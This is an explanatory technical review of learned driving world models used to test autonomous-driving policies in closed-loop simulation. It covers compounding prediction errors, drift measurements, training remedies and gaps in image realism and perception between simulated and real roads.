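# Learned driving world models and the gap to real roads: when simulated safety checks transfer

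## What a driving world model is and how it is used to test a car

A driving world model is a neural network that predicts what a car's sensors will record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the car does. Developers train these networks on recorded drives. NVIDIA used about 21,000 hours of driving for its model, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). To test a car's driving software, an engineer connects it to the trained network. This software, called a driving policy, turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. The policy drives through scenes that the network generates as the car moves, and the engineer counts crashes and near misses. Conclusions drawn from those counts matter for road safety only if they transfer, meaning that they hold in simulation and are also true of the real vehicle on the road.

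Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, define a world model as a mapping

T: S × A → Π(S)

where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, and Π(S) the set of probability distributions over states. Given the present state and an action, T returns a distribution over next states, and the simulator draws one of them. In a driving model the state consists largely of recent camera images, and the action is a movement of the car or a short planned path. The definition contains no mass, friction or momentum. A physics engine computes a braking distance from such quantities, whereas a world model generates images of braking that resemble the braking in its training videos. The survey's phrase for this is that the models are samplers of learned patterns and not solvers of physical evolution. They also keep little explicit record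 of the scene. Of 163 papers that built a model, only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while the simulation ran. A tester who wants to know whether two cars touched usually has to get the answer from a separate program that tracks positions, or from the images themselves.

### One turn of the loop

NVIDIA's set-up shows how policy and model take turns. A simulated drive starts from one real camera image, a line of text about weather and lighting, a map of the street and a set of paths for the other road users. A program called AlpaSim keeps track of where everything is. One turn then runs as follows:

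1. The policy receives the latest camera images and plans a path.
2. AlpaSim moves the simulated car along the beginning of that path and moves the other road users along theirs.
3. The simulator draws the new situation as a bare diagram from each camera's viewpoint, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians.
4. OmniDreams turns the diagram, the text and its memory of earlier images into new, realistic camera images.
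5. The policy receives these images, and the next turn begins.

A rollout is a simulated drive in which the model's own predictions are fed back into it at each step, and its horizon is its length in steps or seconds. The test is closed-loop because the policy's actions change what it observes next. For example, if the policy brakes late, the car ahead fills more of the next image. An error in one predicted image also becomes part of the input for the next.

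Some details of the loop have no counterpart in a real car. The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates images in batches of 16, or 0.53 seconds of video, and the simulated car must commit to its path for the whole batch. At 50 km/h, it travels more than seven metres in that time. NVIDIA normally tests the same family of policies with ten new plans a second and had to slow them down to fit the model. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the planner also makes a new plan every 16 generated images, while a separate controller follows the current plan 30 times a second. Each simulation starts 1.2 seconds before a critical event, and the other road users follow their recorded paths. The paper also ran the recorded human driving through the same set-up to check that the simulator was not itself causing failures, and that driving completed all 90 test events.

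### What a simulator copies and what it makes up

Long before world models existed, engineers ran closed-loop tests in simulators built by hand. The best-known in research is CARLA, which lets testers configure the map, traffic, weather, sensors and vehicle control (*BranchDrive*, 2026). Artists model the streets and programmers write the equations of motion, so a hand-built simulator needs almost no recordings, and a tester can inspect every rule that produced a crash. However, the streets look like a computer game, and a policy trained on real camera images may misread them.

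A reconstruction-based simulator, by contrast, rebuilds one recorded drive in 3D and renders it from nearby viewpoints. The usual technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions and colours until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Nearly everything in the rendered images comes from the recording, which limits the method because the recording holds no information about what the camera never saw, such as the far side of a parked van.

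Generative world models copy much less from any single drive. They may take a first image and a street layout from a recording, but they produce the rest from patterns learned over thousands of hours of other driving. They can therefore generate events that nobody recorded, such as a swerve into the next lane or a snowstorm on a street filmed in summer.

NVIDIA compared its own simulators of these last two kinds. It saved the paths that policies had driven in closed loop, replayed each path through both simulators, and sorted the resulting videos by their average distance from the recorded path. It scored the videos with a standard measure of how much a set of generated videos differs statistically from real ones. Close to the recorded path, the two simulators did about equally well. Farther away, the reconstruction's score worsened quickly, while OmniDreams' score worsened much less. The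 score measures realism, and a realistic street can still be the wrong one. A tester can spot a failed reconstruction because it looks blurred or torn, but a wrong generated scene may look perfect. Zeng and Dong (2026) similarly point out in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better-looking predictions do not necessarily lead to safer behaviour in closed loop.

In a second comparison, NVIDIA ran four policies through 501 scenes in two setups that differed only in the image simulator, and the policies ranked in the same order in both. The test counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of its recorded path, where reconstruction works well. The result therefore shows only that the two simulators agree under favourable conditions.

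Some systems already combine the two approaches. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, feeds reconstructed scenes into a generative model as a reference, so that a particular junction keeps its own buildings and guardrails, and the model fills in whatever the reference does not cover. *ZYT-World* (2026) explains why such a reference is useful. Once a place is no longer in a generative model's limited memory, the model generates it again from general patterns on the next visit, and the street may look different.

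### Why developers want closed-loop simulation

Testing on real roads is a slow way to find dangerous situations. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Yang Ze, who heads the world model team at the Chinese technology company Baidu, says each new version of the driving software needs more than 700,000 km of road testing with a safety operator on board. Most of those kilometres are uneventful. Testers want to study events such as a child running out from behind a van, but they cannot schedule them or ethically repeat them.

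The cheap alternative is to reuse recordings. In an open-loop test, the policy proposes a path at each moment and a program scores it, but the recording plays on unchanged, with the car following the path the human drove. Wang Liang, Baidu's chief research architect for driving, gives Gasgoo an example of where replay fails. If a new software version changes lanes one second earlier than the old one, surrounding drivers on a real road would adjust. In the replay they keep to their old paths, so the scene no longer makes sense.

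*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. First, open-loop tests put the policy only in situations that a human driver got into, so they miss those its own mistakes would create. Second, they often penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the human chose another. Third, they typically leave out the responses of other road users and the consequences of breaking rules. Fourth, closed-loop results depend on the vehicle controller, the simulator's dynamics and chance. Some of the disagreement thus comes from the simulation itself, and a closed-loop score is not automatically more reliable.

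*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same driving policies. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the policies in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The oldest open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the human's path. A smaller distance should go with better driving, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. Across seven policies, the correlation between this distance and closed-loop performance in CARLA was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. UniAD had the smallest distance but ranked second from last in closed-loop driving.

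A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, does far better. It checks each four-second plan for collisions, departures from the road, short times to collision, discomfort and lack of progress. Across eight policies, its total score correlated with closed-loop driving at 0.90. The common claim that open-loop scores predict nothing is therefore out of date, at least for ranking policies on short CARLA routes. The result is less reassuring for safety, because NAVSIM's collision component alone correlated at only 0.45, against 0.83 for progress along the route. All eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so this component barely separated them, and SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came fifth in closed loop.

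The open-loop score also covers only four seconds of driving. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it still predicts how well a policy drives over longer periods. Five policies were scored in open loop over four seconds on 421 scenarios, then drove in closed loop for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. Both tests ran in the same simulator, so a change in image style cannot explain the difference between them. The open-loop score had predictive value for four seconds of closed-loop driving, but the correlation fell steeply over longer drives. A correlation across five policies is rough, but individual cases fit the pattern. DiffusionDriveV2 beats its predecessor, DiffusionDrive, on NAVSIM, yet over eight seconds of closed-loop driving it scored 30 out of 100, compared with 43 for DiffusionDrive and 91 for recorded human driving.

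Neither study used a real car. They show that closed-loop tests catch failures that open-loop tests miss, which is a good reason to use a simulator, but they don't show that the simulator is accurate. A closed-loop test can also create failures if only the tested car reacts to what happens. In the simulator that *Lao Siji* (2026) uses, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. If the tested car stops correctly at a junction and then sets off a little late, a recorded vehicle that cannot brake for it hits it from behind.

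### Who uses driving world models

In February 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo presented its world model, which builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind (Waymo, 2026). It generates both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements from a laser scanner. Engineers can control it with driving inputs, the layout of the road and traffic, or written prompts. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. A more routine use is to revisit a recorded drive in which the car yielded and check whether it could safely have gone ahead. Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable.

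NVIDIA has released the code and trained network of OmniDreams. XPeng uses X-World, which generates seven camera views at once, to evaluate and train policies. Xiaomi feeds generated camera views to its driving software, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also compares six versions of a policy with road tests.

Baidu introduced Apollo World on 3 November 2026. According to DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), every simulated vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in it makes its own decisions and can react to the tested car, and a robotaxi can complete a whole trip from booking to drop-off. Baidu says the system simulates about 100,000 km of driving a day. At that pace, simulating the 700,000 km that a new software version now drives on real roads would take a week. The daily total does not show whether a virtual kilometre can replace a real one.

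These developers all want world models because dangerous events are rare on the road, but that also makes them rare in the training data. ZYT-World deliberately balances its data by weather, speed and manoeuvre, yet rain, fog and snow together make up only about 6% of it, and speeds above 86 km/h less than 1%. Xiaomi adds collisions and near-collisions made in CARLA and other graphics engines, along with hazards from a video generator that staff check by eye. Its model therefore learns about crashes partly from other simulators.

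### What a simulated drive can assert about a real car

Rollout-based verification means drawing a safety conclusion from simulated drives. Engineers do this in three ways, and the world model must meet very different requirements to support each resulting claim.

The most familiar method is to estimate a failure rate by sampling. The tester draws starting scenes at random, in proportions meant to match real traffic, runs one rollout from each and counts the failures. If n independent rollouts produce no failures, the true failure rate p in the simulator is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (At the bound, the chance of seeing no failures is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.) Ten thousand 20-second drives without a failure thus rule out a rate above 3 in 10,000, which still allows one failure every 18.5 hours of driving. Lowering the bound to one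 failure per million hours would take about 540 million such drives. The estimate applies to a real car in similar traffic only if the model produces hazards and outcomes with the right frequencies. Running more rollouts reduces the statistical uncertainty but does not correct any bias in the model.

In a search for failures, an algorithm varies details of the scene, such as a pedestrian's walking speed or the gap to the car ahead, to try to cause a crash. If it finds one, the tester can claim that at least one real situation exists in which this car would fail, but not how often the failure would occur. Only that single rollout has to be realistic, and the tester can often re-enact it on a closed track with a dummy. A search that finds nothing supports a much weaker claim, because the algorithm may have missed the scenes that cause a crash or the model may be unable to generate the failure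 at all.

The most ambitious aim is to prove that no failure exists. To do this, the engineer computes, or safely overestimates, the reachable set, which contains every state the system could enter from given starting states within a given time. If that set contains no crash, the engineer can claim that the car cannot crash from any of those starting states within that time. A single real behaviour outside the model's range is enough to invalidate this claim.

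These claims can fail to transfer to a real vehicle for several reasons. Errors may build up over the rollout until the policy is responding to a scene that could not occur. The images may be wrong in ways that affect the policy's decisions, the simulated car may not move as commanded, or other road users may not react to it as people would. The model may leave out collisions that would happen on a road, or give rare events the wrong probability. A formal proof may hold only for the surrogate, the learned stand-in for the real camera or environment. Developers may not have checked the simulator against real driving, or may have checked only whether it ranks policies correctly when the claim is about a crash rate. Real test drives can correct a simulated estimate only if they represent the traffic in question. Finally, a developer may apply a result outside the simulator's operating envelope,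 the conditions and time horizon for which its results are declared valid.

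## How prediction errors grow over a simulated drive

A driving world model can make only a small error at each step and still end up far from what would have happened on the road. Its one-step error is the difference between the predicted and true next states when the model starts from the true current state. In a rollout, only the first prediction starts from a true state. Each later prediction starts from a scene that earlier errors have already shifted, and adds its own error. Researchers call the resulting growth "compounding error".

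### The standard bound

A short inequality bounds the worst-case error. The true dynamics f turn the current state s and the car's action a into the next state, and the learned model f̂ approximates f. The inequality assumes that a single prediction by f̂ is never wrong by more than ε. It also assumes that, for some constant L, if the car takes the same action in two states a distance d apart, the next states under f are at most L × d apart.

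Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, prove the bound as follows. Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted state ŝₖ and the true state sₖ after k steps. The next error is

eₖ₊₁ = ‖f̂(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)‖

The proof brings in one extra state, f(ŝₖ, aₖ), which is where the real world would go next if it were in the state that the model predicted. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

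eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(ŝₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)‖ ≤ ε + L·eₖ

The ε is the new error from this step, and L·eₖ is the old error after the real dynamics have acted on it. Both drives start from the same state, so e₀ = 0. That gives e₁ ≤ ε, then e₂ ≤ ε + Lε, and after k steps

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose a model misplaces the car by at most 5 cm per step (ε = 0.05 m) and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. After 40 steps, the error is at most 0.9 m for L = 0.95, 2.0 m for L = 1 and 6.0 m for L = 1.05. The gap widens quickly after that:

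| Simulated time | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (20 steps) | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.7 m |
| 4 s (40 steps) | 0.9 m | 2.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 8 s (80 steps) | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 49 m |
| 20 s (200 steps) | 1.0 m | 10 m | 17 km |

The error bound levels off when L < 1, because old errors fade as new ones arrive. It grows linearly when L = 1 and exponentially when L > 1. Exponential growth can make the bound too large to be useful, for example if it guarantees only that the simulated car is within 17 km of its correct position.

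Reducing the one-step error ε adds fewer usable steps to a simulation when L is above 1. Suppose a tester can tolerate an error of 1.8 m, half the width of a typical American lane. At L = 1, the bound stays within that limit for 36 steps, and halving ε doubles this to 72. At L = 1.05, it stays within the limit for 21 steps, and halving ε extends this only to 31, a gain of one second of simulation.

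L depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, not on the network. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, showed how much the system itself matters. They trained neural networks on small artificial systems whose stability they could set with a single number, then had each network predict from its own outputs. In stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady level. Close to instability, accuracy fell quickly, and unstable systems diverged so fast that plotting the error was impractical. Random noise in the system raised the error without making it diverge faster, and the depth and size of the network made little difference. By the time the error levelled off, the predictions were usually already useless for control.

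A car on a road is near the boundary case, L = 1, because a car that is 10 cm too far left stays 10 cm too far left if the driver holds the wheel straight. An error in heading is worse, because at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a heading that is wrong by one degree moves the car another 35 cm sideways every second. A measure of distance between two states therefore has to include heading and speed. The worked example simplifies this by counting only metres.

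### What the bound takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that ε holds on the states the rollout itself visits. Developers cannot measure it there, because they measure one-step error by comparing predictions with the true next frame in recorded drives. Once a simulated car is half a metre off its recorded path, with slightly smeared lane markings ahead of it, no recording shows what should come next. The model may be much less accurate there, since its training data contained nothing quite like that.

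*ATLAS* (2026) and *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) avoid this difficulty with another version of the proof, which adds and subtracts f̂(sₖ, aₖ), the model's prediction from the true state. The formula stays the same, but ε now refers to errors along the true trajectory, which a developer can check against recordings. The drawback is that L becomes the stretch factor of the learned network and has to hold for the predicted states as well as the true ones. A developer can estimate L by slightly changing the network's input and measuring how much the output changes. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) cautions that an estimate below 1 on a sample of states suggests that errors will not explode but does not guarantee it.

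In both versions ε is a maximum, whereas training normally minimises an average. A model that places vehicles to within 5 cm in almost every frame but loses a pedestrian once in ten thousand frames has a very large ε. The bound also assumes a perfect start. If the initial state is wrong by e₀, the bound gains the term Lᵏe₀, so an initial error of half a metre grows to as much as 3.5 m after 40 steps at L = 1.05. A simulator that starts from one camera image has to estimate the speed of every vehicle in it, so initial errors are likely.

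Finally, the proof assumes a deterministic world, but driving world models and real traffic both involve chance. If an oncoming driver might turn or go straight, a rollout in which the driver turns can differ by twenty metres from a recording in which the driver went straight, even though the model has made no mistake. In such cases we have to compare distributions, which takes many rollouts and, ideally, many real drives from the same starting situation, but nobody has such a set of real drives.

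### What a steering policy does to the error

The proof assumes that the real and simulated cars take the same actions. In a closed-loop test, each action depends on the latest images, so the two cars' actions can differ. A car that has drifted left in the simulation will steer right, which changes how the error grows.

Song and colleagues write down the combined factor while analysing how training signals pass through a rollout. With π for the policy and z for the state, a small difference grows in each step by

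∂f/∂z + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂z)

The ∂f/∂z term measures how much a state error grows when the action is held fixed. The product describes the effect through the policy, where a different state leads to a different action, which changes the next state.

Without steering, the car's sideways offset from the lane centre carries over unchanged from one step to the next, so the factor is 1. If the policy removes 5% of the offset in each step, the factor falls to 0.95, and the bound after four seconds drops from 2.0 m to 0.9 m. If the policy overcorrects so strongly that an offset of 1 m to the left becomes 1.05 m to the right, the error grows again, switching sides at each step. Delay can cause the same growing zigzag even when the policy steers much more gently, because the correction arrives when it is no longer needed. This is a concern for simulators such as OmniDreams, in which the car must commit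 to its path for half a second at a time.

Even good steering can correct only the errors visible in the images. If the generated lane markings drift sideways with the car, the policy cannot detect the error, so it remains. Steering also does little to correct errors in the car's position along the road. For example, a policy that holds a steady 50 km/h will not make up two metres that the simulated car has lost.

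Prediction errors are most dangerous when they change a policy's decision. For example, a policy might brake for an amber light when it is more than 30 m from the stop line and drive on when it is closer. If the real car is at 29.9 m and the simulated car is at 30.1 m, the real car continues while the simulated one stops. Within a few seconds, the 20 cm error grows to tens of metres, which no modest value of L can describe. Merging, yielding and overtaking all involve such decisions, and they are among the situations developers most want to simulate.

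### Why a small error does not rule out a crash

Even a reliable bound on the position error would not show whether a simulation predicts collisions correctly, because that also depends on the gap between vehicles. On an empty motorway, a simulated car can be six metres too far back without affecting safety, but beside a parked van, an error of 30 cm may be the difference between passing safely and hitting it.

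The bound does support a conclusion when the gap is large enough. If the simulated car never comes closer than 1.2 m to a parked van and the position error never exceeds 0.9 m, the real car does not hit the van. With an error of up to 2.0 m, the same rollout proves nothing. For two moving vehicles, the gap has to exceed both position errors together. Ordinary city traffic regularly passes parked cars at about a metre, so a simulator with a bound of two metres could not clear an uneventful drive down a residential street. (Formal proofs meet the same problem when they enlarge the reachable set to cover the model's errors.)

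Timing errors cause similar problems. At 50 km/h, a car travels two metres in about 0.14 seconds, which is enough to determine whether it passes in front of a pedestrian or hits them. Testers are most interested in these narrow cases, where the result of a rollout is most sensitive to drift.

Accumulated errors can also bias a safety check towards passing or failing a car. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared rollouts from a driving model with what happened when the car performed the same actions in the actual test environment. The model predicted the driving score less accurately as the rollouts got longer. It reproduced the scores of ordinary lane-following well but overestimated the probability of very low scores, which represent collisions and leaving the road. A tester who counted crashes in those rollouts would have rejected some safe driving. A model that underestimated crashes would be more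 dangerous, because the tester could approve unsafe driving.

### Drift measured in two driving models

There is no agreed way to measure how quickly real driving models drift. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers could stop trusting a rollout when its image quality falls below a threshold, when its statistics depart from those of real video, or when human viewers notice that it is fake. None of these criteria measures the car's position.

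*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of evidence for simulators and, as a first trial of them, measures drift in metres. It tests Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), two models that anyone can download and steer along a chosen path. Vista generates video one short clip at a time, while Epona generates it frame by frame. The test uses 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres.

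For every clip, the researchers gave the model a path to follow and let it generate the video. A separate network, the ACT-Estimator, then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the images. On real footage, its estimated path was off by 0.77 m on average, so differences of that size between the models mean little.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
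| Version more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Manoeuvre matches the command | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Final position within 3 m of the commanded one | 8% | 28% |
| Drift | 1.06 m per second | 0.53 m per second |
| Usable horizon | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos score better than Epona's on the Fréchet Video Distance, a statistical measure of realism, and more clearly so on the version that is sensitive to motion. Epona scores slightly better on a third measure of realism, which compares only the shapes of the driven paths. Epona also follows commands better on every measure and drifts half as fast, so a developer who chose a simulator by its video scores would have picked the model that follows the policy's commands less closely. A good video score is therefore no evidence that a model follows commands well, though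 two models are too few to establish how common this reversal is. Its cause is unknown because the two models differ in design, training data and size.

The usable horizon is the longest tested time for which the average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 m, half of a 3.6 m lane. With a looser limit of 3 m, Vista reached 2.8 seconds and Epona stayed within the limit for the whole test. Both models matched the command clearly more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. Epona was almost perfect on curves and at constant speed. But both models were poor at following commands to start or stop, which matters more than the averages suggest. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes about two seconds of hard braking, which would fit within Epona's 3.2 seconds, but Epona simulates stopping poorly.

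Even these horizons may be too long. The researchers averaged the distance over the clip up to each point in time. If the car drifts steadily away from its path, its distance at the end is about twice the average, so a car that meets the 1.8 m limit on average may already be a full lane width away. They also averaged over all 400 clips, and many individual clips were worse. On the other hand, the measured distance overstates how far the car drifts sideways out of its lane, because part of that distance lies along the road and the estimator's own error adds to it.

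In both models the distance grew almost linearly with time, as the bound predicts for L = 1. Epona drifted about 5 cm per tenth of a second, the same as ε in the worked example. The linear growth suggests a consistent bias, because independent 5 cm errors to the left and right at random would largely cancel and leave the car only about 30 cm off after 40 steps.

Compounding does not explain all of the error, however. Vista's clips are 25 frames long, or at least two seconds at the usual 10 to 12 frames per second, so it had exceeded the half-lane limit before it reused any of its own output. Up to then it was failing to follow the command, and a method that only prevents errors from compounding would not have helped.

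The most important limitation is that Oefinger and colleagues measured drift against the commanded path rather than the movement of a real car. A model that carried out a right-angled turn at 100 km/h exactly as commanded would have zero drift, though any real car would skid off the road. The horizons of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds therefore measure how long the simulated car follows its commands, not how long the simulation stays realistic.

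### Training a model on its own output

Ordinary training uses only real frames as input, but in a rollout the model receives its own imperfect frames, which it was not trained on. Training also weights each one-step error equally, although early errors have more time to grow. At L = 1.05, an error in the first step is nearly seven times as large by step 40.

One remedy is to let the model practise on its own mistakes. *HorizonDrive* (2026) does this in four steps:

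1. Developers train a normal driving model on clean recordings.
2. The model generates a long rollout from a recorded start, using the controls from the recording, and its images gradually degrade.
3. Developers feed a stretch of these degraded images back in as history and train the model to produce the real frames that came next in the recording. They begin with badly degraded stretches from late in the rollout and move on to milder ones.
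4. The corrected model, which is too slow for interactive use, trains a faster one. The fast model generates ten frames at a time, and during training it continues for 20 such chunks, so that it also gets corrections on its own long rollouts.

The researchers compared HorizonDrive with three other methods for reducing drift, which they retrained using the same data and base model. On nuScenes drives of up to about 20 seconds, HorizonDrive had a Fréchet Video Distance of 93, compared with 148 to 161 for the others. Its average error in the car's heading was 2.6 degrees, compared with 3.3 to 3.8.

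When the researchers left out only the recovery training of step 3, the video score worsened sharply, from 93 to 142. The heading error rose slightly, from 2.60 to 2.76 degrees, and the error in the driven path hardly changed (3.27 to 3.30 on the paper's scale). So recovery training mainly improved how the video looked. The length of the practice rollouts affected the motion more, since the path error was 5.42 with one chunk instead of 20. This fits the Vista and Epona result, in that picture quality and obedience to commands depend on different things.

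The method also has a more basic limit, because it needs the true continuation as a target and only the recorded drive has one. If a policy swerves off the recorded path, there is no real footage to correct the model with. A network that has learned to pull a drifting scene back towards a normal drive might also do so when the policy is actually leaving the road, which would hide the failure the tester is looking for. Tests against recordings of normal driving cannot detect this. HorizonDrive can also generate videos lasting minutes, but the researchers show these only as examples and give no measurements.

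Outside information can also limit drift in a rollout. In NVIDIA's set-up, OmniDreams receives a street diagram at each turn of the simulation, so small errors in the images do not change the recorded positions of the vehicles. The model still relies on its memory for details the diagram leaves out, such as a cyclist's outstretched arm. SWM, a model described by Wang and colleagues, retrieves real images of the city it is simulating and uses them as reference points.

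### Predicting several steps at once

Errors compound because the model uses its own predictions as input, so a model that does this less often should drift less. A 20-second drive at 30 frames per second takes 600 predictions if the model generates one frame at a time, but about 38 if it generates 16 at a time.

Song and colleagues used simulated humanoid robots to test a model that takes the current state and the next few actions and predicts all the resulting states in a single pass. Its error still grew, but much more slowly than that of a model predicting one step at a time. The robots performed best when the model predicted two or four steps per pass, and worse with five.

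Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, go further by skipping the intermediate states. Their model takes the starting state and the entire sequence of actions, up to 100 in training, and predicts only the final state. This replaces L in the bound with δ_K, the largest error the model makes when it predicts K steps ahead in one go. They acknowledge that this shifts the difficulty to training, because the state after 100 steps is much harder to learn to predict than the next one.

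The trade-off often improved accuracy. For a simulated running robot under a trained controller, the new model's squared error after 100 steps was 0.45, compared with 11.0 and 25.6 for two earlier models that predict recursively. But for a walking robot, the new model's error rose from 3.7 after 100 steps to 18.9 after 200, a longer span than it was trained on. When the running robot moved at random, one of the older models was more accurate after 200 steps. Li and colleagues also retrained an older model to predict distant states, and it improved similarly, so the training goal seems to matter more than the design of the network.

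Neither approach carries over easily to testing a car. To predict 100 steps ahead, the model needs all 100 actions in advance, but in a closed-loop test the policy chooses each action only after receiving the result of the last one. A prediction of the final state also leaves out everything in between, including any collision. Predicting in chunks is a compromise, because longer chunks reduce drift but also make the policy drive for longer without new images, which slows the simulated car's reactions.

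### Predicting in a compact latent space

Much of a camera image is irrelevant to driving. A model that predicts every leaf and reflection can make errors in all of them and then feed those errors into its next prediction. Some researchers therefore have the model predict a latent state, a short list of numbers that summarises the scene.

Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, measured how prediction errors compound for quadrotor drones. They divided a model's error in a rollout by its error when it received the true states as input, to isolate the effect of compounding. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the ratio was about 2.4 for a model that predicted the drone's position, speed and orientation directly, and about 1.4 for their latent model.

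Latent prediction alone did not make the forecasts accurate, however. The direct model's estimate of the drone's position was off by 8.8 m on average, and the latent model's was still off by 5.6 m when an ordinary network converted its latent state into positions. The error fell to 1.4 m only when Rao and colleagues replaced that network with standard equations of motion and used the latent state to make small corrections. A rival latent model with the same equations had an error of 1.5 m. Most of the gain therefore came from the equations. Developers can also use known equations of motion for the tested car, but no such equations exist for pedestrians.

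*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) combines latent prediction with direct prediction for driving. Driving software condenses its camera images into a latent state, then plans from it. FlowSim predicts that latent state and passes it directly to the planner, without generating images. Each step takes about 0.05 seconds. The researchers, at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, judged FlowSim by the distance between the path the software planned from the predicted latent state and the path it planned from the real one.

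When FlowSim worked step by step, this distance grew from 0.38 m after half a second to 0.58 m after two seconds. When it predicted each moment directly from a real recorded frame, the distance started higher, at 0.49 m, but reached only 0.52 m. With a second driving system, the distance after four seconds was 0.66 m for direct prediction, 0.99 m for a simulator that generated images, and 0.61 m for a reconstruction-based simulator. Missing information about which vehicle in one frame was which in the next was a major source of drift. Without it, FlowSim's step-by-step error with the second system after four seconds rose from 0.77 m to 1.97 m.

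These figures depend heavily on the recording. FlowSim started from a real frame and also received the recorded positions of the car and all other road users at the moment it was predicting. The test therefore measured how well it could describe a future that its inputs already largely specified. In a genuine closed-loop test, the policy creates a future that was not recorded. Wu and colleagues show just one such case, in which a car ahead that stopped at a red light in the recording keeps driving. FlowSim produced plausible results for 5.5 seconds, but there was no real drive to compare them with.

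FlowSim also works with only one version of one driving system. Its latent states come from a particular image-processing network, so a developer who retrains that network must also train a new simulator. The simulated drive contains no images, so the network never runs during the test. If the network would overlook a dark-clothed pedestrian at night, the test can reveal this only if FlowSim has learned to reproduce the mistake.

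## Errors in images, vehicle physics and reactions to the car's actions

A simulated drive can be wrong even before errors accumulate. The generated images may hide a pedestrian from the driving policy, the simulated car may brake harder than real tyres would allow, or the simulated driver behind may not react to the braking. Each error undermines a different conclusion about a real vehicle, so developers have to measure each one separately.

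### What the cameras show

A policy can respond only to what it detects. One useful test of a generated image is therefore whether detection software works as well on it as on a real one. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLens*, ran this test as part of a benchmark that scores driving world models on 24 measures. These cover picture quality, 3D consistency, how planners drive in the generated scenes, how well perception networks work on them, and human ratings. For the perception part, the researchers took networks trained on real driving and ran them on videos from six models, all published by 2025. Higher scores are better:

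| Task | Real video | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping lanes and road edges | 40.6 | 35.6 (DiST-4D) | 18.3 (MagicDrive) |
| Detecting objects in 3D | 44.7 | 33.2 (DiST-4D) | 22.0 (OpenDWM) |
| Tracking objects over time | 36.3 | 15.3 (DiST-4D) | 6.9 (OpenDWM) |
| Predicting which space is occupied | 37.1 | 26.8 (DriveDreamer-2) | 23.1 (MagicDrive) |

Even the best model lost more than half of the tracking score. Tracking depends on each vehicle staying recognisable from frame to frame, and a planner needs the same continuity to estimate how fast a vehicle is approaching. As with Vista and Epona, the better-looking model was not the more useful one. Human annotators rated OpenDWM's videos the most realistic, though at only 2.76 out of 10, but it had the lowest detection and tracking scores.

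*NVIDIA OmniDreams* also shows that the standard video score, Fréchet Video Distance, is a poor measure of what a policy needs. At one stage of training, the distance worsened only from 26.8 to 31.7, but a vehicle detector's score on the images fell from 0.378 to 0.221. When NVIDIA later tried a faster image decoder, the distance worsened much more, from 24.8 to 45.4, but the detector's score fell only from 0.400 to 0.376.

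Poor images can make a safe policy look dangerous. In WorldLens, a classifier was on average 97% confident that real pedestrians were pedestrians, but only 49 to 77% confident for generated ones. If a policy runs over a generated pedestrian, the tester can't be sure it would have hit a real one too. Images can also be too clean. Before training OmniDreams, NVIDIA removed recordings with visual faults such as chromatic aberration, which puts coloured fringes around objects. This improves the video, but a policy confused by such fringes could pass the test and fail on the road.

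### Planners inside generated worlds

Liang and colleagues also let a pretrained planner drive through scenes from five world models. A separate traffic program moved the vehicles, and the world model turned each new situation into camera images. The planner drove five routes on maps of Singapore and Boston. A drive ended when the car reached its destination, hit something, left the road or ran out of time.

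The planner scored between 71 and 79% on the NAVSIM measure in open loop, depending on the world model, but completed only 7 to 14% of the route on average in closed loop. Liang and colleagues report frequent collisions and drifting off the road, though they don't give separate counts. Their closed-loop scores for avoiding collisions (82 to 91%) and staying on the road (91 to 97%) are much higher than the completion rates, probably because the scores cover short stretches of driving, whereas a single crash ends the route.

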